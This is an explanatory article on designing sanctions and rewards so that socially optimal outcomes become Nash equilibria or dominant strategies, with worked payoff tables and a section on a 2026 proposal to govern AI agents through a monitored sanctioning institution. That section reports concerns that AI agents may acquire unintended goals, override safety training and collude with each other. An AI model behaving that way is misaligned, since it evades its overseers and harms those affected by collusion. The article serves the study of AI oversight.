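# Reverse mechanism design: using sanctions to turn socially optimal outcomes into Nash equilibria

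## What does it mean to change a game with sanctions?

"Reverse mechanism design" is an informal name for a procedure in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A designer picks the outcome that is best for the group as a whole, works out what each party would gain by departing from it, and sets a penalty for departing that is larger than the gain. Each party then has a selfish reason to keep to that outcome. Parking fines and penalty clauses in contracts work roughly like this. The procedure draws on the economics of taxation and crime, and on a branch of economic theory called mechanism design. Some AI researchers have recently adopted it as a way to govern groups of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little human direction.

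### A game in which both players lose by acting sensibly

A game consists of players, a list of actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. For example, two players might be fishing crews that have agreed to limit their catch. Each can comply with the agreement or violate it. If both comply, each gets 3. If both violate, each gets 1. If only one violates, the violator gets 5 and the other gets −3. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

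| | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 3, 3 | −3, 5 |
| Player 1 violates | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 complies, player 1 gets 5 by violating and 3 by complying. If player 2 violates, player 1 gets 1 by violating and −3 by complying. Violating is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. The deviation gain is how much a player gains by violating instead of complying while the other player's action stays the same. Here it is 2 if the other player complies and 4 if the other player violates. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both violate and each gets 1.

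Both players would have preferred the payoff of 3 that each gets from joint compliance. The social optimum is the combination of actions with the highest total payoff. Here it is joint compliance, which has a total of 6, while each of the other three combinations has a total of 2. Adding payoffs across players only makes sense if the payoffs share a unit, such as money. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

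The other standard way to predict play is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own action. Joint violation is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to complying would lower their payoff from 1 to −3. Joint compliance is not, because a player who switched to violating would raise their payoff from 3 to 5. The two combinations in which only one player complies are not equilibria either, because that player would gain by violating.

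A Nash equilibrium is a weaker basis for prediction than a dominant strategy. A player's equilibrium strategy is sure to be a best choice only if the others play theirs, and it can be hard to justify assuming that they will, particularly when a game has several equilibria. For this reason, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper on influencing games from outside, prefer to assume only that players avoid dominated actions, which few people would dispute. An action is dominated if another action never does worse and sometimes does better.

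### Subtracting a sanction

Suppose now that an outsider wants the players to comply. The combination of actions that the designer wants is the target profile; here it is joint compliance. The outsider announces that anyone who violates will suffer a sanction, a loss imposed because of what that player did. The game before the announcement is the base game. The modified game has the same players and the same actions, and only the payoffs differ:

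modified payoff = own payoff in the base game − sanction

With a sanction of 5 per violation, a lone violator gets 5 − 5 = 0, and two violators get 1 − 5 = −4 each.

| | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 3, 3 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 violates | 0, −3 | −4, −4 |

Complying now gives the higher payoff in both columns (3 against 0, and −3 against −4), so it is the dominant strategy, and joint compliance is the only Nash equilibrium. With a sanction of 1, violating would still have been the better action. When both players comply, neither is sanctioned and each gets the full 3. A player who complies alone still gets −3, because the sanction lowers the violator's payoff without compensating the victim.

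A designer could aim for the same result by removing the forbidden action. A speed limiter in a car does this, whereas a speeding fine leaves the driver free to speed and pay. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, calls the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement. In a building run by AI controllers, regimentation would block any command that breaks the rules. Sanctions are a form of enforcement. Agents can still break the rules, so sanctions work only if doing so leaves them worse off than complying.

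### Where the idea comes from

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private return on an investment, which goes to the investor, from the social return, which also includes gains and losses to everyone else. Investors consider only the private return. When the two returns differ, the pursuit of private profit no longer maximizes total output. Pigou thought this was a prima facie case for state intervention, including taxes and subsidies.

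One of Pigou's cases resembles that of the fishing crews. A tenant farmer near the end of a lease has an incentive to take as much out of the soil as possible, and the yield may then stay low for years, at the owner's expense. Leases commonly imposed monetary penalties on tenants who failed to return the land in decent condition. These penalties are sanctions in the sense above, written into a private contract. Pigou then turned to harder cases, in which one person serves another for pay and incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation.

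Economists now call a tax on such harm a Pigouvian tax, and in its textbook form it equals the harm done to others. A sanction meant only to deter is based instead on the violator's own gain. In the running example, a player who abandons joint compliance gains 2 and reduces the other player's payoff by 6. The tax would therefore be 6, while a sanction meant only to maintain joint compliance would be based on the gain of 2. Either can stop the violation, but the tax makes the player take account of the damage and leaves open whether the act is worth doing despite the tax, whereas the deterrent sanction presupposes that somebody has already decided against the act.

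Half a century later Gary Becker brought crime under the same analysis. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats offences as another class of activities that harm outsiders. In its account, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view criminals have much the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs, so changing the costs should change their behaviour without any reform of character.

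Catching and convicting offenders uses resources, so Becker looks for the level of enforcement that minimises the total loss from offences and from fighting them. At that level, some offences will usually still take place and some offenders will go unpunished. The modified game above has no such trade-off, because detection there is certain and uses no resources.

### Mechanism design, or game theory in reverse

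The third source is mechanism design, for which Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. It is nicknamed "reverse game theory" because it involves starting from a desired outcome and looking for rules that would produce it, whereas ordinary game theory involves predicting what people will do under given rules.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for the prize, traces the field to Hurwicz's work of 1960. Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, the requirement that participants do best by reporting their private information truthfully. Myerson gave the most general form of the revelation principle, that any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism can also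 be produced by one in which participants report their private information directly and honesty is their best reply. A mechanism may have several bad equilibria as well as a good one, and Maskin gave the first general answer to when a designer can get rid of the bad ones.

An example from Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives the flavour. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. There are two possible states of the world, which the consumers can tell apart and the authority cannot. Their rankings, best first, are these:

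| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants each consumer to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking them which state holds would not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and will always report state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and will always report state 1. Instead, the authority has Alice choose "Top" or "Bottom" and Bob choose "Left" or "Right", and commits to a rule without knowing the state: Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob, Alice's best reply is Top, and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob's best reply is Right, and the outcome is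 gas.

This is the design of a new game. "Top" and "Left" mean nothing outside the authority's procedure, and the authority controls the outcome because it does the choosing. A designer who relies on sanctions usually has less control. The players, their actions and most of their payoffs already exist, and the designer can only add something to the payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe several people in this position, such as a network manager who cannot rewrite the communication protocols and a broker who cannot change the rules of somebody else's auction. The outsider in their own model has even less power, because it can promise payments but cannot take money away. A sanctioner, who detects violations and imposes the losses, needs the power to take money away.

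The two kinds of designer also differ in what they know. Maskin remarks that a government which knew the best provision of public goods in advance would have a trivial problem, since it could mandate that provision by law. Mechanism design is theoretically interesting because governments usually lack this knowledge. The basic sanction scheme assumes that the designer knows both the target profile and the payoffs, so the only remaining problem is getting people to obey the law. This problem does not arise when the government supplies the goods itself, but it does when the outcome consists of what many separate people do. Becker begins his essay with this problem, observing that lawmakers do not take obedience for granted.

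The phrase "reverse mechanism design" is loose, because mechanism design is already game theory in reverse. People who use the phrase for sanctions mean that a designer starts with the social optimum and works backwards to the payoffs that would sustain it. This is a simple form of mechanism design without private information.

Haghpanah and Hartline's *Reverse Mechanism Design* (2015) had already used the phrase for a problem about selling, without sanctions. Its full text also circulates as *Multi-dimensional Virtual Values and Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2014). A monopolist offers a product in high and low quality to buyers whose tastes it cannot observe. The usual method assigns each buyer a "virtual value", a corrected valuation constructed so that the expected virtual value of what the monopolist sells equals its expected revenue, and then uses these values to find the best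 selling mechanism. With two qualities, there are many ways to construct virtual values and no general method for finding the right one. Haghpanah and Hartline therefore fix a simple mechanism, a single price for the high-quality version only, and solve for the virtual values that would prove it optimal. Under certain regularity conditions, such values exist if buyers who value the product more are also relatively less sensitive to its quality. The "reverse" in the title refers to working from the mechanism back to the virtual values.

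### A proposal for groups of AI agents

In January 2026, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues proposed in *Institutional AI* that sanctions could be used to align AI agents, that is, to keep their behaviour in line with what people intend. Most alignment work trains the individual model. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this will not be enough, for three reasons. Models can acquire goals their developers did not intend. They may override their safety training when it gets in the way of a goal. And agents that behave well individually may drift into collusion when they interact. The running example illustrates this third problem, since each agent does well by its assigned objective and the harm appears only in the combined result.

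Their remedy is an institution outside the agents. In section 5.1 of the paper they write the modified payoff as

uᵢᴵ(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

where a is the combination of actions that all the agents choose, uᵢ is agent i's payoff in the base game, Sᵢ is the sanction, and the raised I marks the payoff under the institution. The argument then takes one step. At the social optimum some agent could gain by deviating; if the sanction exceeds the largest such gain, deviating leaves that agent worse off than complying, and the social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium.

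Pierucci and colleagues slightly overstate this result. They write that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, but their derivation assumes that everyone else plays the social optimum. It therefore covers only the left-hand column of the tables above and establishes only that universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. They also call the sanction a Pigouvian correction, although they base its size on the deviator's gain rather than the harm to others. The basic construction still works despite these errors, but the first matters a lot to anyone who cannot count on the other agents complying.

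The scheme works only if the institution can monitor, adjudicate and enforce. It must detect departures from the prescribed behaviour through signals an outsider can observe, weigh the evidence to decide whether a violation took place, and impose a sanction that changes the agent's payoff.

Pierucci and colleagues propose building sanctions into a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and the moves between them. In one version, an agent starts as active and can be warned, then fined, then suspended, but it can regain standing by behaving well. A written manifest lists the forbidden actions. A component called the Oracle compares the agents' logs and messages with the manifest, and another called the Controller imposes the sanctions. A companion paper tests the design on AI agents that might collude in a simulated market.

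They argue that the approach is attractive partly because it saves work. Certifying a population of agents by inspection would mean examining each agent and then each pair, since two harmless agents can be harmful together. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs. The graph needs checking only once, however many agents pass through it, and after that the work is to keep track of each agent's standing. But their checklist also requires that the sanctions exceed the gains from deviating. Those gains depend on what the agents want and what the situation offers them, so they can't be determined from the graph alone.

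## How large must a sanction be?

If the sanctioner sees and punishes every violation, the required size of the sanction depends on the designer's goal. A fairly small sanction can make compliance the better choice for a player who expects everyone else to comply. In many games, a player who expects the others to violate will comply only if the sanction is larger.

### Making joint compliance an equilibrium

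Write t for the target profile, tᵢ for player i's part in it and t₋ᵢ for the parts of all the other players. Player i suffers a flat sanction Sᵢ for any action other than tᵢ. If the others comply, player i gets uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) by complying and uᵢ(aᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − Sᵢ by choosing some other action aᵢ. Violating brings no gain if

uᵢ(aᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − Sᵢ ≤ uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

which is the same as

Sᵢ ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

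The right-hand side is the deviation gain. A player with several ways to violate will look for the most profitable one, so the sanction has to cover the largest gain:

**Nash condition:** Sᵢ ≥ the maximum, over all aᵢ other than tᵢ, of uᵢ(aᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

If this holds for every player, nobody gains by violating alone, so t is a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. Otherwise, some player gains by violating alone, and t is not an equilibrium. In the running example, the only possible violation gains a player 2 when the other player complies, so any sanction of 2 or more makes joint compliance an equilibrium.

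This derivation does not require t to be the social optimum. An outsider who wanted player 1 to comply while player 2 violated could make that outcome an equilibrium by sanctioning only player 1 for violating, with a sanction of at least 4. Player 1 would then get −3 and player 2 would get 5. Because the method can stabilise bad targets as well as good ones, somebody has to choose the target on other grounds.

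### Making compliance dominant

For compliance to be dominant, the designer has to repeat the comparison for every combination a₋ᵢ of actions that the others might choose. Complying now gives uᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ), and violating gives uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Sᵢ. Complying is strictly better in every case if the sanction exceeds the largest gain in any case:

**Dominance condition:** Sᵢ > the maximum, over all aᵢ other than tᵢ and all a₋ᵢ, of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

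The dominance threshold is never lower than the Nash threshold, because this maximum includes the case where everyone else complies. In the running example, the dominance threshold is 4, the gain from violating when the other player also violates.

The dominance condition also requires the designer to know much more. With 100 agents and two actions each, the Nash condition involves, for each agent, one combination of the others' actions, while the dominance condition involves all 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹). If only the number of other violators matters, this falls to 100 cases, from 0 to 99.

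### Three ranges in the running example

The two thresholds divide the possible sanctions into three ranges.

| Sanction on each player | Best reply to compliance | Best reply to violation | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Violate | Violate | Joint violation |
| Between 2 and 4 | Comply | Violate | Joint compliance and joint violation |
| Above 4 | Comply | Comply | Joint compliance |

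With a sanction of 3, for example, the modified game is:

| | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| Player 1 violates | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who expects the other to comply gets 3 by complying and 2 by violating. A player who expects the other to violate gets −3 by complying and −2 by violating. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so joint compliance and joint violation are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player complies with probability one half. If both violate, they get −2 each, compared with 1 each without the sanction. A sanction in the middle range can therefore leave the players worse off than no sanction, unless they get the fines back.

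*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes the same progression for shared resources such as pastures and fisheries, using only the order in which players rank the four outcomes. Enforceable sanctions can make joint cooperation more attractive than being the only defector, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cooperation is then stable, but a player who doubts that the others will cooperate will still defect. If a further change makes being the only cooperator better than joining in general defection, the game becomes what Bruns calls Concord, where cooperation is dominant. In the running example, these changes happen at sanctions of 2 and 4.

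### The gap in the Institutional AI proof

The formal argument of Pierucci and colleagues consists of two equations. Equation 1 is the modified payoff and equation 2 is the proof. They write a° for the social optimum and a′ᵢ for a deviation by agent i, and they define the gain as Δuᵢ = uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a°₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a°). If the sanction S is larger than every agent's gain, then

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a°₋ᵢ) − S < uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a°₋ᵢ) − Δuᵢ = uᵢ(a°).

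The left-hand side is the deviating agent's payoff, and the right-hand side is the payoff it would have got by complying. The proof is correct as long as "every agent's gain" means the gain from each agent's most profitable deviation. It establishes the Nash condition with a strict inequality.

It does not establish the stronger claim of dominance, which the paper repeats later when it calls for incentives that "make compliance dominant regardless of agent dispositions". In the running example, a sanction of 3 exceeds the largest Δuᵢ, which is 2, yet an agent facing a violator still does better by violating. Monderer and Tennenholtz, whose main theorem concerns dominant strategies, write the corresponding inequality for every combination of the others' actions. The companion paper on simulated markets, *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and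 colleagues, 2026), also uses a single threshold. It compares the expected sanction with the extra profit from colluding and gives no separate condition for dominance.

The proof is easy to repair by using the larger maximum, and in some games it needs no repair. If the running example is changed so that a lone violator gets 6 and a lone complier gets −1, the deviation gain is 3 when the other player complies and 2 when the other player violates. The gain is largest when the other player complies, so a sanction above 3 satisfies both conditions. A fishery might be like this if restraint by the other crews leaves more fish for the one that cheats. The middle range of sanctions also has different equilibria in this game. With a sanction of 2.5, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, and the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player violates.

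So the gap matters when compliance becomes more attractive as more others comply. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds a similar dividing line for a principal (the party that offers the contracts) whose trade with each agent affects the other agents. If the principal can neither steer the agents to its preferred equilibrium nor offer them different contracts, total trade falls when agents become more eager to trade as others trade more. These restrictions have little or no effect when agents become less eager as others trade more.

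### Why a second equilibrium is a problem

Joint violation was the only equilibrium before the sanction, so the players are probably violating when it arrives and expecting each other to continue. With a sanction of 3, a player who complied alone would see their payoff fall from −2 to −3. Recommending joint compliance may still be enough in a small group whose members can talk to each other, since both players prefer it and neither gains by departing from it alone.

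How much trust does compliance take? Suppose that player 1 thinks player 2 will comply with probability q. With a sanction of S on each player, complying has an expected payoff of 3q − 3(1 − q), or 6q − 3. Violating has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) − S, or 4q + 1 − S. Complying is better if

q > (4 − S)/2.

With a sanction of 2.5, player 1 must be more than 75% confident that player 2 will comply in order to comply as well. This threshold falls to 50% with a sanction of 3 and to 25% with 3.5. Raising the sanction within the middle range makes the good equilibrium less fragile, although it does not change the set of pure equilibria.

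Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, points out that economists have been reluctant to assume that a planner can choose which equilibrium people play. Pessimistic beliefs can be self-fulfilling. For example, investors may stay out of a worthwhile project because they expect others to stay out. Much of the literature therefore aims for a stricter goal, unique implementation, which means choosing incentives that make the target profile the only equilibrium.

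### Removing the bad equilibrium with unequal sanctions

The obvious way to get a unique equilibrium is to sanction both players by more than 4. This is more than the designer needs. Suppose that player 1 faces a sanction of 4.5 and player 2 a sanction of 2.5:

| | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 3, 3 | −3, 2.5 |
| Player 1 violates | 0.5, −3 | −3.5, −1.5 |

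Compliance is dominant for player 1, who gets 3 instead of 0.5 if player 2 complies and −3 instead of −3.5 if player 2 violates. Player 2 has no dominant strategy but can work out that player 1 will comply, in which case player 2 gets 3 by complying and 2.5 by violating. Joint compliance is therefore the only equilibrium.

Joint compliance is the only equilibrium exactly when both players' sanctions are above 2 and at least one is above 4. If neither sanction were above 4, violating would remain a best response to violation, so joint violation would also be an equilibrium. If either sanction were 2 or less, the player facing it would not strictly prefer to comply when the other complies. The two thresholds add up to 6, compared with 8 if the designer makes compliance dominant for both players.

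Economists call this approach "divide and conquer". With more players, the designer puts them in order. The sanction on the first player has to work whatever the others do, the sanction on the second has to work if the first complies, and so on, until the last player needs only the sanction that satisfies the Nash condition. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) credits Segal with proving that any scheme with a unique equilibrium must win the agents over in some such sequence when each agent's incentives depend only on that agent's own action and agents want to do more when others do more. In complicated games, an agent may have to appear in the sequence more than once.

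Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, reached a similar result for teams, using rewards. In the model, each agent has one task. Working has a cost but guarantees that the task succeeds, while a shirker's task may still succeed by luck. The project succeeds, and the agents get their rewards, only if every task succeeds. Lecture slides by Winter (2024), with the same title, include a case with three almost identical agents, a cost of about 1 and a 50% chance that a shirker's task succeeds. An agent who expects both colleagues to work needs a reward of 2, because working raises the project's chance of success from 50% to 100%. The agent needs 4 if only one colleague is expected to work, and 8 if both are expected to shirk.

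Rewards of 2 for everyone add up to 6 and make joint effort an equilibrium, but everyone shirking is an equilibrium too. Rewards of 8 for everyone add up to 24 and make working dominant. Rewards of 8, 4 and 2 add up to 14 and make joint effort the only equilibrium, provided that indifferent workers choose to work. The cheapest scheme that guarantees effort therefore pays nearly identical people very different amounts for the same work. Winter shows that all the rewards must differ if and only if each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the previous one did.

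A reward that works costs money, but nobody pays a sanction that works, at least if detection is perfect. The advantage of unequal sanctions is therefore that they reduce the penalties the designer must be able to impose. Only one player has to face a penalty above 4, and a little over 2 is enough for the other. This could matter if, for example, one player has posted a large deposit and the other has few assets to lose.

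If the players differ, their order matters. Suppose that player 1's deviation gains are still 2 and 4, while player 2's are 3 when player 1 complies and 10 when player 1 violates. Putting player 1 first requires a sanction above 4 for player 1 and above 3 for player 2, or more than 7 in total. Putting player 2 first requires more than 12, because player 2's sanction must exceed 10 and player 1's must exceed 2. The heavy sanction should go to the player whose gain depends less on what the other does. Chan derives a general version of this rule for a large class of games, in which the principal should start with the agent that has the lowest "weight". In the original example the weights are equal, so either player can go first.

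Unequal sanctions have drawbacks besides the apparent unfairness. Player 2 complies only because of what player 1 will do, so player 2 must know about player 1's sanction and expect player 1 to respond to it sensibly. A heavy sanction on player 1 would not reassure player 2 if it were secret. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when offers are public, but not when they are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer keeps the same beliefs about the others' offers.

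### Other ways to get everyone to comply

Heijmans argues that the unequal treatment follows from assuming that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. If each player instead sees a slightly inaccurate signal of how attractive cooperation is, cooperating is dominant at very high signals and dominated at very low ones. A player with a slightly less extreme signal can infer that the other player has probably seen a similar one. Repeating this reasoning for less and less extreme signals leaves only one equilibrium. In the two-player case, each player acts as if the other would cooperate with a probability of one half.

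Heijmans illustrates this with two players who can each pay a cost c to join a project, which gives each of them a benefit b if both join. With known payoffs, the planner has to offer one player a subsidy of c, enough to make joining dominant. With uncertain payoffs, a subsidy of c − b/2 to each is enough. If c is 4 and b is 6, the planner offers each player 1 instead of offering one player 4. By the same reasoning, the running example would need a sanction slightly above 3 on both players, because above 3 complying is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to comply or not.

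The thresholds again add up to 6, but now they are equal, so a designer who can impose at most 3.5 on each player could still use this scheme. But it relies on a particular theory of how people reason under uncertainty. If the players know the payoffs and have both settled into violating, sanctions of 3.1 give neither of them a reason to stop, whereas unequal sanctions would give at least one of them a reason.

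A designer may also be able to use weaker sanctions if the players can make agreements. Winter shows that equal rewards at the lowest level, 2 each in the example above, are enough if one counts only equilibria that no group of players would want to leave together. A sanction slightly above 2 then rules out joint violation, because both players would gain by switching to compliance together.

Incentives are also cheaper when agents act in sequence, as Winter notes. Suppose that player 2 sees what player 1 does before choosing, and that only player 2 faces a sanction, of 2.5. Player 2 will then copy player 1, so player 1 gets 3 by complying and 1 by violating, and complies without a sanction. A sanction of 5 on player 2 would remove player 1's reason to comply, because player 2 would comply regardless and player 1 could get 5 by violating.

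### What happens at exactly 2 or 4

With a sanction of exactly 2, joint compliance is a Nash equilibrium but a poor prediction of what players will do. A player gets 3 from either action if the other complies, and does better by violating if the other violates, so violating weakly dominates complying. With a sanction of exactly 4, complying weakly dominates violating, but joint violation is still an equilibrium because a player gets −3 from either action if the other violates.

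One response is to assume that people who are indifferent do what the designer wants. Novikov (2026) calls this the "benevolence hypothesis" in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey comparing Western work on incentives with a tradition that began in Soviet control theory. Novikov reports that the Soviet school adopted the hypothesis by default. Designers who don't want to rely on it can add an arbitrarily small bonus for following the plan or, when using sanctions, set the sanction slightly above the threshold. There is then no smallest sufficient sanction, because any number above 4 works and there is always a lower one that is still above 4. This complicates proofs but makes little practical difference.

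### Games with many actions

A fishing crew can usually exceed its quota by a small or large amount. Suppose that exceeding it by x tonnes gains the crew 4x − x² while the other crew complies. The gain peaks at 4, when the excess is 2 tonnes, so a flat sanction must be at least 4 to satisfy the Nash condition. But the condition applies to each action separately, so the sanction can also vary with the excess, as long as it at least equals the gain in each case. An excess of half a tonne, for example, requires a sanction of only 1.75.

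The form of a sanction matters most when the sanction is too low to secure full compliance. With a flat sanction of 3, the crew still exceeds the quota by 2 tonnes and keeps a profit of 1. The sanction does not reduce the violation at all, because a crew that will pay it anyway may as well take the most profitable amount. A fine of 3 per tonne is also too low for full compliance, which would take 4 per tonne, but it cuts the excess from 2 tonnes to half a tonne. A designer who is unsure how much the crew gains from a violation therefore has a reason to prefer a fine that rises with the violation.

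With infinitely many actions, there may be no largest gain from a violation. For example, if a player can choose any number below 1 and gains that number, there is always a more profitable violation. A sanction of 1 still exceeds every gain, so the designer can use the least upper bound of the gains in place of the maximum. Monderer and Tennenholtz extend their theorem only to games in which payoffs change continuously and each set of actions includes its limits, which guarantees that a largest gain exists.

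### Sanctions that depend on what the others did

So far, the sanction on a player has depended only on that player's own action. If the sanctioner can also take the others' actions into account, it can set the sanction according to the gain from violating in each case. In the running example, it could impose 2.5 on a player who violates alone and a heavier sanction of 4.5 on each player if both violate. Complying then gives a player 3 instead of 2.5 if the other player complies, and −3 instead of −3.5 if the other violates. Compliance is therefore dominant for both players, without a sanction of more than 2.5 on anyone who violates alone.

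Novikov and Tsvetkov proved a general result of this kind in 2000, which Novikov describes in the survey. In their model, a principal wants each of several agents to carry out a planned action, and each agent's costs depend on what all of them do. If an agent follows the plan, the principal reimburses the cost of doing so, given what the others actually did, and adds a small bonus. An agent who departs from the plan gets nothing. Following the plan is then dominant for every agent. Novikov calls this result "decomposition of the agents' game", because each agent can decide without predicting what the others will do. If the payment instead depends only on the agent's own action, the plan is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is guaranteed to be unique and dominant only under further conditions on the costs.

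Such payments also protect against collusion. The Nash and dominance conditions only rule out gains from deviating alone, so a group might still gain by violating together at everyone else's expense. Novikov reports that Goubko tested the incentive schemes on agents who can form coalitions and pay each other. If the payments depend on everyone's actions, following the plan is dominant for every coalition as well as for every agent. If they depend only on each agent's own action, the plan is stable against every coalition only when the costs satisfy a system of inequalities.

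In practice, the sanctioner would have to know what every player did before setting any one player's sanction, and the rules would have to make each player's penalty depend on the others' conduct. Chan notes that a principal who could write contracts like this could easily induce a unique equilibrium in most such models, but that in many real situations the principal can only contract with each agent separately.

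## Do rewards work as well as sanctions, and what does each cost?

A designer who cannot fine people can still offer to pay them for complying. *K-Implementation* considers an outsider that can neither fine players nor forbid actions, and can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can observe the players' actions, and that players believe its promises and avoid dominated actions. The outsider must therefore make every unwanted action dominated, as cheaply as possible.

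### Promises that never fall due

In the paper's opening example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half of what it would get there alone.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

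Each agent wants to avoid the server the other chooses, and neither has a dominant action. The outsider promises to pay 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast server, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast server is now dominant for agent 1 (13 against 4, and 6 against 2), and the slow server is dominant for agent 2 (4 against 3, and 12 against 6). The agents end up on different servers, so neither promise falls due and the outsider pays nothing. The promise to agent 1 works like insurance against agent 2 also choosing the fast server.

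### The price of a target profile

The same reasoning gives the price of any target profile t. Let Vᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the payment promised to player i for complying when the others play a₋ᵢ. The outsider promises nothing for violations, since that would only make them more attractive. Complying is then at least as good as violating if, for every a₋ᵢ,

Vᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ the maximum, over all aᵢ, of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

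This is the dominance condition with a reward in place of the sanction, and with a separate amount for each thing the others might do. Once compliance is dominant for everyone, the others will play t₋ᵢ, so the outsider pays only the amount it promised for that case. In all the other cases it can promise as much as it likes. A little extra there also provides the strict inequality that dominance requires, at no cost. This gives their Theorem 1, for finite games in which every player has at least two actions:

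price of t = the sum, over all players i, of the maximum, over all aᵢ, of uᵢ(aᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(t).

The price is the sum of each player's largest gain from deviating alone from the target. It is zero if and only if the target is already a Nash equilibrium, so an outsider with a reputation for keeping its word can turn any existing equilibrium into a dominant choice for free. The social optimum of a prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to pay for it.

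### Four per round, or nothing

In the running example, each player would gain 2 by deviating while the other complies, so the price is 4. The outsider could promise 2 to each player if both comply, and 5 to a player who complies alone.

| | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 5, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Player 1 violates | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Complying is now as good as violating if the other player complies, and better if the other violates. The outsider pays 4 each time they play. If the outsider could not make the reward depend on the other player's action, it would have to promise each player 4, or 8 in total, to make compliance dominant.

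The price of 4 is the minimum, and at that price it is also a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to comply and player 2 to violate, because player 2 gets 5 either way. That outcome would cost the outsider 5. A reward slightly above 2 for joint compliance removes this equilibrium.

The sanction of 5, by contrast, costs nothing as long as the players believe it would be imposed, because it applies only when someone fails to comply. Rewards have to be paid whenever someone complies, so the better a reward scheme works, the more often the designer has to pay. If the two players met every day for a year, rewards would cost 1,460 and sanctions nothing.

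*Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) defines leverage as the rise in the players' total payoff minus what the designer spends. In the running example, the total rises from 2 to 6 and the designer spends 4, so the leverage is zero. A designer who used sanctions would get the same rise without spending anything. Leverage counts the payments as a loss to the designer but not as a gain to the players. This makes sense for a designer on a budget, but for the designer and players together, the payments are only a transfer.

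Rewards do better when the temptation is smaller. In an example from the same paper, the police hold two bank robbers. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three if both testify against each other. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four. Their boss, Al Capone, promises each of them money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. Both then stay silent, which saves them four years in total and costs Capone the equivalent of two, so the leverage is two.

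Promises can also make people worse off without ever having to be kept. The robbers have a third option, confessing to the robbery, and if either confesses, both get four years. Joint confession is therefore already an equilibrium, though bad for both, and by the corollary the police chief can bring it about with promises he never has to keep. He promises a shorter sentence to a robber who confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus a share of the loot to one who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing becomes dominant, so both confess, neither promise falls due, and each robber serves four years instead of three.

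### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison of 4 with 0 counts only the payments due when all players comply. Both schemes also require someone to monitor the players, which has a cost even if there are no violations.

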